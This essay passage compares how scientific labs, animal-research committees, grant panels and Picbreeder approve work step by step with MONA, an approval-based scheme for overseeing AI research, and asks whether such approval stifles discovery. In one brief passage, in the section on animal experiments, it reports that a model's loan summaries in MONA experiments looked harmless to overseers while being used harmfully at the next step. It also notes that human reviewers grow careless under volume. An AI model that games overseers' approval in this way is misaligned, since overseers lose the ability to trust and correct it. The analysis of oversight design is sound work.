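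Baker and Dunbar identified four standards that the group used to judge proposals:

- whether the results would be interpretable
- whether the experiment was likely to work
- whether it was worth the effort
- whether other scientists would accept the result

An overseer can apply all four standards without predicting a discovery, and Ellen's hypothesis hardly came up. But they favour established methods. The leader kept asking which treatment was the "industry standard", and a new technique isn't standard when somebody first tries it.

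*Inside regular lab meetings* (Philipps and Paruschke, 2023) reports similar observations from optical physics. It covers 39 weekly online meetings of a team of about 25 people in Germany. Students gave most of the talks, and senior scientists joined every discussion of them. In one discussion, a senior scientist asked a doctoral student about a procedure and ended up outlining a new experiment. The head of the team added that the university had the equipment for it. Comments like these suggested new work but also kept it within the team's existing programme.

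Although the timetable was weekly, each person's work was reviewed less often. Twenty-two students gave a total of 30 talks over the year, so a typical student presented to the whole team only once or twice. The team's head said that before the pandemic he had also questioned people about their research on the way to lunch.

### From the grant to the bench

A scientist's work passes through several kinds of approval, and they cover very different amounts of it.

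| Decision | Who approves it | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| A research programme | A funding agency | Usually several years |
| A person's project | The group leader | Months or years |
| The next experiments | The leader and colleagues, mostly by asking questions | Usually weeks |
| Procedures on live animals | An ethics committee | Named procedures on a stated number of animals |
| Choices at the bench, such as which dish to prepare first | Nobody | Minutes or hours |

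*Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism* (Owen-Smith, 2001) describes a laboratory where lower-level decisions received much less supervision than higher-level ones. Owen-Smith spent 11 months with 26 people who studied a moth's sense of smell. The director won the grants, hired people and assigned them to projects. A postdoc hired to record from nerve cells had to keep roughly to that work, while doctoral students got a general topic and narrowed it down themselves. One student said that the director exercised very little control from day to day or even month to month, apparently because he thought it "better to let them go and not interfere".

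Jim couldn't have approved each step. His researchers came from nine disciplines, and some did work he couldn't do himself. Even a supervisor with the same training as the researcher would have struggled, because much experimental skill is hard to write down, and checking it means spending days at the bench. Jim relied on the weekly meetings. He gave few orders there, but people learned from his questions which problems he cared about and what evidence he would accept, so he could leave the choices to them. Owen-Smith adds that in the extreme case, options that go against a leader's priorities don't occur to the people in the lab.

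This is the closest thing in a human laboratory to approval in training, which can also prevent some kinds of proposal from being made. But Jim's researchers had other sources of ideas and other people to please. One postdoc had his own fellowship and felt free to ignore Jim.

Approval also depended on who was asking. Researchers in the laboratory traced nerve connections with either cobalt, a slow and awkward dye whose behavior everyone knew, or dextrane, which was faster but less well understood. When Jim suggested that Frank, his second in command, go back to cobalt, Frank said it was a pain and took six days. Jim dropped the matter, although Frank's dextrane work had not succeeded yet. Some weeks later a graduate student, Caitlin, showed pictures she had made with dextrane and gave the same reason for using it. Jim pressed her repeatedly, and she soon switched to cobalt.

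Jim had a scientific argument. Caitlin needed to see what connected to a single brain structure, and dextrane might leak out of it. But he had let Frank use a dye with the same unknowns. Trusting someone with a long record can be sensible when the work is hard to check. It also means that a supervisor may reject a good proposal from a newcomer and approve a worse one from an established colleague, and any new AI system would start as a newcomer.

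Dunbar thought the scientists he studied owed their success largely to their choice of topics. They reasoned in the same ways during discoveries as during routine work, but they had taken on hard problems for which few techniques existed, and they ran both risky and safe experiments. If he is right, the approvals that matter most for discovery are those for programmes and projects, at the top of the table. But he had deliberately picked outstanding laboratories, so he couldn't compare them with ones that took similar risks and failed.

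### Changing an approved animal experiment

Animal research has the most formal system of advance approval in the table. In the United States, a committee at the scientist's institution must approve the work before it starts. The committee must also approve any significant change to a project under way, according to *Protocol Review Resources* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) sets out which changes count as significant and who has to agree to them.

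| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A new species, a new study objective, a new lead scientist, greater pain or invasiveness, or a risk to staff | Approval by the committee or a member it designates |
| A different anaesthetic or experimental substance, or a different number of procedures on each animal | A veterinarian confirms that the change fits a policy the committee has already approved |
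| More animals | Office staff can process it under an existing committee policy |
| New staff other than the lead scientist | An administrative check of training and qualifications |
| Corrected typing errors | Office staff can process it without telling the committee |
| Fewer animals | Nothing |

Significant unapproved changes are serious enough that an institution may have to report them, according to the training provider CITI Program. But the rules are also meant to avoid wasting the committee's attention, and the final guidance doesn't require notifying committees of corrected typing errors. AAU and COGR (2014), two associations of American research universities, had objected to the draft on the grounds that such notices would be a burden with "absolutely no benefit".

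A scientist who gets a surprising result can therefore often respond quickly. Trying another substance may need only a veterinarian's agreement, if the committee already has a suitable policy. Approval is slowest when the surprise changes the question the study is meant to answer, because the scientist then has to go back to the committee.

Most of the rules sort changes by how much harm they could do, and hardly at all by how promising they are. Sorting by harm is much easier than the forecasting that MONA requires. Developers could copy the arrangement by requiring approval only for an AI's risky steps, which would leave far more room for discovery. The arrangement works for animals because people can list in advance most of the changes that might hurt them. But the loan summaries in the MONA experiments would have passed as harmless, because the harm came from how the model used them at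 the next step.

### An AI in the postdoc's place

Defenders of stepwise approval can fairly point out that human scientists already make discoveries while other people review their work. But each review covers a lot at once. The meetings that Fugelsang and colleagues analysed covered an average of about 14 experiments and 35 results each. This fits the advice from MONA's designers to use large steps, and it doesn't support approving single commands or pipette transfers.

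The reviewers had also seen the latest results before they discussed what to do next, as reviewers can under stepwise approval. A bad decision in a laboratory usually wastes a few weeks, after which everyone can see that it was bad.

Faster experiments could upset this arrangement. Ellen's group had five or six weeks to think while it waited for an answer. An AI that runs its experiments on a computer might have the answer in minutes. If it completed 1,400 experiments a week, its overseers would need 100 meetings of the kind Fugelsang's team studied, or would have to review 100 times as much work in each one. People also become less careful as requests pile up, as Anthropic's testers did. The problem is smaller in biology, where an AI still has to wait for cells to grow.

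Shared training is harder to replace. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and all but two compared one piece of biology with another, so the people in the room could usually follow them. He thought these groups reasoned well because their members had overlapping backgrounds and common goals but each knew something slightly different. In psychology experiments, groups of strangers asked for new ideas do no better than individuals. It helps that an AI has learned from the same textbooks and papers as its overseers, but it may connect fields that no single overseer knows all of. A leader can manage experts he doesn't fully understand, as Jim did by trusting them and by questioning their results before he put his name on a paper.

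Incentives supported that trust. Postdocs in Jim's laboratory depended on yearly performance reviews for their salaries, and a false result would have damaged their reputations as well as his. Human laboratories combine loose approval of steps with strong rewards for outcomes. This is good evidence that approval at the time of action can coexist with discovery, at least when the steps are large. It is much weaker evidence for training on approval, because the scientists had spent years learning from what worked and what didn't. If Ellen's frozen tissue gave a clear signal, she would get the credit and would trust her own judgement more next time. An AI trained only on approval would have received its score at the meeting, weeks before anyone looked at the tissue.

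## Grant committees and unusual ideas: what advance approval selects for

Ellen's group leader was deciding on a few weeks of work, whereas grant committees decide on several years at once, knowing little beyond what the applicant has written and published. They have done this for decades, so economists can compare their decisions with what happened afterwards.

The best-studied grant committees are those of NIH, the American medical research funder. Its standard project grant, the R01, usually lasts three to five years. A panel of scientists in the field reviews each application, and up to three of them read it closely and give it a first score. The panel drops roughly the weaker half of the applications without discussion, then debates and scores the rest. NIH converts each application's average score into a percentile, where 0 is best, and generally funds applications in that order until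 the money runs out.

Grant review is approval at the time of action, since most applicants can't do the work without the money. It also has some of the effects of approval in training, because scientists who need grants learn what committees like.

### How reviewers score new ideas

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school as an experiment. They received 150 short proposals for research on hormonal disease and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's names.

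To measure novelty, a librarian labelled every proposal with the standard keywords used to index medical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords, for example, has 66 keyword pairs. Proposals counted as more novel if more of their pairs were new, meaning that no earlier paper had both keywords.

The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points (about one standard deviation of the scores) lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

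The experimenters assigned evaluators at random but couldn't do the same with novelty, so they estimated the novelty penalty from 689 scores after adjusting for each proposal's topic and presentation and for its author's record. Without those adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjustments may well be right, but the result depends on them so heavily that it is weaker than it first appears. Boudreau and his colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

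Their other main finding is more secure because it rests on the random assignment. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a drop of about one point from the most distant proposals to the closest. This is probably because experts notice more flaws. An overseer who doesn't understand a proposal would probably ask a specialist, who will tend to be harsher. That would put unusual proposals at a disadvantage if overseers sent only those to specialists and approved familiar ones with little scrutiny, but not if every proposal got an equally harsh judge.

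### Penalties for risk

A research idea's novelty doesn't determine how risky it is. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) separated novelty from risk using data on 103,164 cycles of NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They asked whether scientists who had taken more risk with a grant were less likely to have it renewed. They used four measures of risk because no single measure is satisfactory.

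| What counted as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Results at the extremes of success or failure | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Work that disrupted earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| A move away from the scientist's own previous work | 6.9 points lower |
| A topic far from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points lower |

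Novelty was associated with a higher renewal rate, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest interpretation of the medical school experiment. Perhaps committees like new ideas as long as they expect them to work.

A penalty for risk may be sensible, because scientists can be overconfident and a funder with limited money has to refuse somebody. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at what happened after renewal to see whether the penalty was too large. If committees hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky ones that pass should do better than the safe ones. By one measure they did, as patents cited papers from the risky projects more often. This suggests committees were turning down some risky projects that were better than the safe ones they renewed.

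However, a renewal committee can see what the first grant produced, so some of the penalty may be for having failed rather than for proposing something that might fail. The sample also contains only scientists who had already won a grant, and Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty would be larger if they could include everyone who applied. According to the current summary of their paper, new investigators face a sharper penalty, much as the newcomer Caitlin got less freedom than Frank in the moth laboratory.

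Studies of European funders have found a similar pattern. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), which uses all the applications to a leading Swiss funding programme, reports that scientists with a record of novel work applied more often but got lower ratings and less money. The European Research Council (ERC) aimed to fund high-risk ideas, yet an analysis of its early grants found that applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win. According to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim*, the analysis also found that overloaded panels were taking short cuts.

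Refusals can also change what scientists try next. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, compared ERC winners with unsuccessful applicants. Only early-career winners did significantly more highly novel work than the comparison group, partly because the unsuccessful applicants did less of it than before. The researchers cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. If so, a refusal affected a scientist's later choices as well as the rejected project. Critics fear the same effect from training an AI on approval.

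AI may be adding to the pull toward familiar ideas. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the amount of AI-written text in confidential proposals from two large American universities and in public grant summaries. Among proposals by the same scientist, those with more AI-written text tended to be closer to what the agency had funded the year before. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use. The study found no such advantage at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of American science.

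Bland wording alone could have explained this, so the researchers had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021. The rewriting barely changed how distinctive the summaries were, which suggests that the ideas themselves had become more conventional. The link with AI use is still only a correlation, and scientists may use AI more when they are writing a routine proposal.

### How much the scores predict

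This matters because review scores do carry information. In 2015, two economists tested the scores on 137,215 R01 grants that NIH had funded since 1980. They compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, previous grants, experience and institution, so that panels would get no credit for simply backing famous people.

A score about 10 percentile points worse was still associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The difference was larger for the most cited papers, with 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. This counts against the view that review mainly rewards mediocrity.

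In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-analysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH by then rarely funded applications with worse scores. Among these grants, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity.

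They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The NIH scores gave 0.54. Even among grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

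The two analyses don't really conflict. Citations vary enormously between grants, so a score can be a poor predictor for any one grant and still be useful to an agency that awards thousands. The economists estimated that, for every 20 grants, those scored near 0 produced one more paper in the top 0.1% than those scored near 10. Such papers are so rare that this difference doubles the average. For a scientist whose proposal is near the funding line, the decision is close to a lottery. Fang and colleagues proposed using an actual lottery among the top 20% of proposals.

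Both analyses leave out the applications that NIH refused, because a breakthrough that never got funded has no papers to count. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes 165 grants that would normally have missed the cut but were funded when an American stimulus law gave one NIH institute extra money. They had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants that had made the cut. The institute evidently had more good proposals than it could normally fund, although the 165 were near misses and not ideas that reviewers had found absurd.

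### Funding people for longer

A funder can also approve a scientist and let them choose the projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, appoints its investigators for renewable terms of several years. Investigators can change direction without asking, and HHMI tends to be lenient at the first review. An NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a described project, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant.

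In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

The HHMI scientists published an estimated 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, and their topics changed more. Azoulay and his co-authors think this suggests that the scientists were taking more risks.

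The flops are weaker evidence of that than they seem. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, flops remained about the same share of the total. The rise in top papers is stronger evidence, because it was much larger than the rise in output.

The most serious reply is that HHMI's committee may be good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work, for reasons that don't appear in a publication list. The weighting can correct only for what the researchers could measure. An HHMI appointment also brings money and prestige, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of freedom. The ERC's long and generous grants are a useful check, and they increased novelty only among early-career scientists.

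If freedom did cause most of the difference, the result favours large steps, because one approval of a person covered years of choices that no committee reviewed. But HHMI also renewed appointments according to what people had achieved, so it was rewarding outcomes, though more patiently than NIH. MONA never rewards later results, so it would have no equivalent of that renewal.

### Karikó's refused grants

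Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989. She wanted to use messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the parts of the cell that make proteins, as a drug. A patient's own cells would make the missing protein if given the right RNA. In 1990 she applied for a grant to develop the idea and didn't get it. Funders kept rejecting her applications for years, and in 1995 the university demoted her.

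The reviewers' doubts were reasonable. RNA breaks down easily, it was hard to get into cells, and many scientists thought DNA was more likely to work for the same purpose. RNA also turned out to provoke inflammation, which would have made it dangerous as a drug.

Karikó stayed at the university with the help of colleagues who gave her laboratory space and a salary. In the late 1990s she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine and had funding of his own. They found that immune cells reacted strongly to messenger RNA made in the laboratory but not to transfer RNA, another natural kind of RNA, which they had used as a control. Cells chemically modify many of the building blocks of transfer RNA, so Karikó and Weissman put modified building blocks into messenger RNA, and the inflammatory reaction largely disappeared.

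Karikó and Weissman published the result in 2005, and few people took much notice. Fifteen years later, BioNTech and Moderna used modified messenger RNA in their COVID-19 vaccines. The two researchers won the Nobel Prize in medicine in 2023.

The decisive experiments would have been easy to approve, because a control had behaved differently from the sample it was compared with, and a few weeks' work could help show why. Committees were refusing something much larger, a programme to turn a fragile molecule into a medicine. A laboratory head could have approved just the next experiment without believing in the medicine. But somebody had to keep Karikó employed until that experiment came up, and a series of small approvals doesn't guarantee that.

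### LIGO's forty years of approval

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) had almost the opposite experience. Einstein's theory of gravity predicts that violent events in space send out waves that stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how lasers might detect them. A wave of strength $h$ changes the length $L$ of one of the detector's arms by about

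$$\Delta L = hL.$$

For a plausible wave, $h$ is about $10^{-21}$. LIGO's arms are 4 kilometres long, so the change in length is about $4\times10^{-18}$ metres, which is hundreds of times smaller than a proton. Weiss listed the sources of noise that could hide such a change and estimated the size of each.

NSF paid for small prototypes and then for a study of what full-sized detectors would cost. Its board approved construction in 1990, although some astronomers objected that the money would do more good elsewhere. The detectors searched from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. NSF had already agreed to pay for a more sensitive version, which detected two colliding black holes in September 2015. By then the foundation had spent about $1.1 billion.

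| | Karikó's RNA research | LIGO |
|---|---|---|
| Could the goal be stated in advance? | Yes, but nobody knew how to get past the inflammation | Yes, with a target sensitivity and a list of noise sources |
| How long did approval last? | Funders mostly refused it | NSF renewed it in stages for about 40 years |
| Did funders tolerate failure? | Her lack of grants cost her her position | Yes, because the plan allowed for the first detectors to find nothing |
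| Could a refused idea go elsewhere? | Yes, it was cheap enough to continue on a colleague's money | Hardly, because few governments could afford it |

Both projects had clear goals that could be stated in a sentence, but LIGO had the advantage that its overseers could measure progress long before any discovery. A stage succeeded if the engineers reduced the noise by as much as they had promised, even if they detected no gravitational waves. Nobody could set similar milestones for turning RNA into a drug, because the most important one, finding the effect of modified building blocks, was the discovery itself.

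LIGO is better evidence about difficult engineering than about exploratory steps, because most physicists already believed in gravitational waves. Astronomers had seen pairs of orbiting stars losing energy at the predicted rate. The surprises came later, beginning with black holes heavier than many astronomers had expected. LIGO does show that an expert committee, in this case at NSF, can support a project through decades without a result if it can tell why there isn't one yet.

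People remember Karikó because she was right. Committees also refused many scientists whose ideas would have led nowhere, and those scientists are mostly forgotten. A funder generous enough to back her in 1990 might have had to back many of them too. Refusing her was a serious mistake, but we can't say the policy behind it was bad without knowing how many failed ideas a more generous policy would have funded.

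### Somewhere else to go

Karikó's idea survived partly because the people who refused her couldn't stop anyone else from helping. Asking a second reviewer is useful only if they might disagree with the first, and grant reviewers often do disagree. Wang reports an Australian analysis that simulated assigning different reviewers to 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% missed out in some of the simulations, and only 9% of all the applications won funding in every simulation.

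Many applicants never seek the second opinion. According to research that Boudreau and colleagues cite, scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. Suppose that each panel has an independent 20% chance of funding a project, and that 40% of scientists give up after each refusal. The chance that the project ever gets funded is

$$\frac{0.2}{1-0.8\times0.6}\approx 38\%.$$

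If everyone kept applying, three attempts would give a 49% chance of approval and five would give 67%. As with the auditors in the lidar project, the gain disappears if every panel refuses for the same reason, such as a shared belief that RNA is too fragile to be a drug.

Funders in different countries may disagree for reasons unrelated to the science. The United States paid for LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector with arms kilometres long, and France and Italy paid for another, called Virgo. German and British physicists also wanted a detector of that size but couldn't get the money, so they built one with 600-metre arms.

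Some funders are trying to get the same benefit from a single panel. Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one programme guarantee funding for a proposal, even if the others disagree. NSF has proposed trials of such "golden tickets". Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists typically prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree, and estimated that acting on this preference would change about 10% of marginal funding decisions.

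Wang tested whether one enthusiastic reviewer is a good sign, using 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. One rule picked papers that a single reviewer had liked much more than the others did, and another picked those with the best average scores. Each rule could pick a number of papers equal to 10% of those the conference had accepted that year. The papers with the best averages ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone supporter, which did about as well as papers chosen at random.

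These were finished papers, though, and citations can understate the value of an idea that takes 15 years to matter. The reviewers were also only giving scores, and someone with a single golden ticket might choose more carefully. Still, the result suggests that a lone supporter on a panel usually doesn't know something the others have missed.

Weissman knew how immune cells behave, needed a better vaccine, and could pay for a few experiments without anyone else agreeing that RNA would become a medicine. A typical reviewer of Karikó's applications lacked that combination. An AI company that has one team score its system's proposals has nobody in that position, and using many copies of the same AI model as judges wouldn't help much, because they would tend to miss the same things. The company could instead give several overseers from different fields their own small budgets and let any of them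 approve a test. This would also give harmful proposals more chances to be approved, so it makes sense only for experiments that are cheap and safe if they fail.

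## Picbreeder: people choosing each step with no goal in view

From August 2007, visitors to Picbreeder, a website built at the University of Central Florida, could breed pictures in roughly the way people breed dogs, by picking the ones they liked and seeing what offspring they produced. A person chose every step, but the site had no overall target and visitors did not have to say what they hoped to achieve. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted over 7,500 published images after three years, including recognisable faces, birds and fish.

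### How to breed a picture

A visitor saw 15 images at a time. She picked one or more as parents, and the software produced 15 new images that resembled them, with random differences. She could publish an image she liked, and anyone else could then use it as a starting point.

Picbreeder did not store a picture as a grid of pixels. It stored a formula for working out the brightness of any point from its position:

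$$\text{brightness}=f(x,y,d).$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the point's coordinates, measured from the centre of the picture, and $d$ is its distance from the centre. Colour pictures need two more outputs, for hue and saturation. The formula $f$ is a small network of simple functions, such as sine waves and bell curves, that feed into one another. These functions can produce the symmetry and repetition found in real objects. For example, the bell curve $e^{-x^2}$ equals 0.78 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=-0.5$, so a pattern computed from it looks the same on the left and right. A sine wave repeats, so it produces stripes.

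To make offspring, the software randomly changed the strengths of the connections between functions, and sometimes added a new function or connection. The networks started tiny and grew over generations. Offspring usually inherited their parent's regularities, so a symmetrical shape tended to stay symmetrical as it gained detail.

The results depended on people's choices as well as the formulas. When Secretan and colleagues bred pictures by random selection for similar numbers of generations, they got structured patterns that resembled nothing in particular. The average published image took about 150 generations. People usually tire of this sort of selection after 10 to 20 generations, but Picbreeder users could share the work by continuing from each other's pictures.

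### From a crescent to a skull

One of the site's best-known images is a skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Woolley and Stanley (2011) traced its ancestors in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. These ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and nothing about them suggested a skull. Visitors had kept them because they were appealing in their own right.

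*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, had a similar experience. He was breeding variations on an alien face, with no intention of making a car, when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like a car's wheels.

Woolley and Stanley then tested whether a computer could breed such pictures when given them as targets. They kept Picbreeder's software but replaced the visitor's choices with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target. Each run lasted up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15.

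| Target picture | Generations people took | Successful attempts by the computer, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| "Warp" | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The line of choices that led to the skull involved about 1,100 pictures (74 × 15). Each of the computer's attempts went through as many as 4.5 million pictures and failed. Woolley and Stanley argue that the scoring eliminated the skull's natural ancestors, such as a doughnut, because they did not look like a skull. A more accurate measure of likeness would have given those ancestors even lower scores.

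The comparison favors the visitors because they only had to find something interesting, while the computer had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target after it had turned up, and any other striking picture would have served as well. They acknowledge that a person who set out to breed that skull from scratch would almost certainly fail too. They think the site's real achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures. That standard is more reasonable for a website than for a laboratory that has promised to cure a particular disease.

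The failure also depended on the search method. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce the error. They rearranged the skull's network into regular layers, and gradient descent then produced an effectively identical skull. Gradient descent could therefore reach a known target, but somebody had to discover the skull before it could be used as one.

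The copy was also harder to build on. Adjusting a single connection in the original network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, and the result was still a skull. Similar adjustments to the copy produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and his colleagues, who include Stanley, suspect that large AI models have the same hidden disorder and that it makes them less creative, but they can't establish that from pictures this simple.

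### Robots in a maze

The car whose wheels evolved from an alien's eyes gave Stanley the idea for novelty search, an algorithm he developed with his student Joel Lehman. It keeps whatever differs most from what it has already found. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, novelty was a measurable substitute for how interesting Picbreeder's visitors found their pictures.

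For Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, the main test was a simulated maze. A small neural network steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit, and the computer bred better networks by selection. One version favoured robots that finished closest to the exit. The other ignored the exit and scored each robot by how far its finishing point $x$ was from the $k$ most similar finishing points so far, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

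$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

A third version selected robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Search for novelty | Search for the exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

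The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, and a robot has to move away from the exit before it can get there. The search for the exit kept rewarding robots that got stuck in these dead ends, and did no better than chance. Novelty search soon ran out of new places to get stuck, so a robot could then finish somewhere new only by steering around walls, and eventually one reached the exit. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as the search for the exit.

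Novelty search stops working in the version with missing walls, because a robot can wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. Lehman and Stanley had also designed the original mazes to mislead a search that measures distance to the exit, and they warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". It did beat the goal-seeking version at a less contrived task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its robots covered an average of 4.0 metres, compared with 2.9 for the goal-seeking version.

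### "Does this bring us closer?" and "Is this interesting?"

Stanley and Lehman conclude from this work that the steps leading to an ambitious result seldom resemble it, so anyone who judges steps by apparent progress will reject the ones that matter. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the problem is worse for more ambitious goals, because a measure of progress becomes less informative as the goal gets more distant. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman give the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues although nobody in the early twentieth century was aiming for it.

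If they are right, an overseer who wants a skull and judges each picture by whether it brings her closer to one will never get it. MONA's overseer would have the same problem, because she would have no reason to predict that a doughnut would be useful.

However, an overseer can forecast whether a step will be useful without measuring how closely it resembles the goal. The search for the exit went wrong because it measured distance in a straight line. An overseer with a plan of the maze would measure along the corridors, and would approve a robot that moved away from the exit to follow them. Someone who knew how Picbreeder's formulas worked might also have seen that a symmetrical ring was a good start for a face. Krebs's discovery of the urea cycle fits the claim badly too, since nearly all his experiments had an obvious connection with how the liver makes urea. Stanley and Lehman's conclusion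 is most convincing for discoveries so distant that nobody knows even part of the route to them.

Picbreeder is also a success for human approval. A person approved every ancestor of the skull without knowing where it would lead. Visitors judged whether a picture was interesting, not whether it would succeed or was even a reasonable bet on some later result, and a long series of these judgements led to pictures nobody had imagined. Nobody had to recognise the value of an early step, which critics of stepwise approval say an overseer can't do.

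The site's rules helped because one visitor's interest was enough to keep a line of images going, and nobody could veto it. Ratings were somewhat informative, since the 763 top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image (0.37 against 0.09). But these figures imply that only about 37% of the top-rated images came directly from a top-rated parent. If visitors could have continued only from top-rated images, they would have lost the routes that led to most of the top-rated images. Grant panels that fund only what reviewers agree on take a similar risk.

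Visitors also had two advantages over someone who approves research. They saw each picture before choosing it, so their job was like deciding which of 15 finished pilot experiments to follow up. The software also did not learn from their choices, so it kept making random changes, including ones that people had ignored many times before. An AI trained on approval would learn what its overseers found interesting and offer more of it, which might leave them with fewer surprises.

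In a later experiment, reported in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2012), a person looked at how a set of robots behaved in a maze and picked the promising ones. The person could then breed from them, start a short novelty search from them, or have the computer optimise them towards a goal. This method solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. By the clock, it took between an eighth and a tenth of the time, even though the computer had to wait for the person.

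This is good evidence for approving large steps, because the person made a few choices and the computer explored between them. It is weaker evidence for judging steps by how interesting they are, because the option to optimise reintroduced a goal, and someone watching robots in a maze may find it hard to ignore the exit.

### AI models as the visitors

Approving steps because they look interesting takes a lot of human attention, so developers may want AI models to do it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which models that can interpret images replace the visitors. In each run, the models bred and published 2,000 pictures. The researchers then measured how much the pictures varied, both in how they looked and in what they seemed to show. Higher numbers mean more variety.

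| Who chose | Variety of appearance | Variety of subject |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the original site | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| A model | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| A model, with a quarter of its selections made at random | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| A model given 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model's collection was barely more varied than the random one, although its pictures were more recognisable. It kept returning to the same images and published dozens of slight variations on them. Showing it more of its earlier choices did not reliably help. When it could see ten earlier turns, it produced large numbers of nearly identical pictures of soda cans seen from above.

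People and models both bred an image of a car, but by different routes. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The model's line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then the car, so most of its steps were already related to cars. This is only one pair of examples, but it fits the researchers' impression that people take larger leaps.

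Giving the model a personality helped most. Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 short character descriptions and assigned one at random to each session. The resulting collection scored slightly higher than the human one for variety of subject, but 10–20% of its images were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. The captioning model described these in many different ways, which probably inflated the score. The experiments mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Current models might choose better, though the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the same test.

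A company that used one model to decide which research steps were interesting would therefore risk getting many versions of the same idea. This is another reason to use several human overseers with different tastes.

### When each picture is an experiment

Breeding a picture takes very little time, and a person can judge it at a glance. Ellen, the graduate student in the immunology laboratory, waited five or six weeks for each result. At that pace, the 74 rounds of selection that produced the skull would take at least seven years, even if a laboratory could run all 15 experiments in a round at once. People overseeing slow experiments don't have time to follow up everything that interests them.

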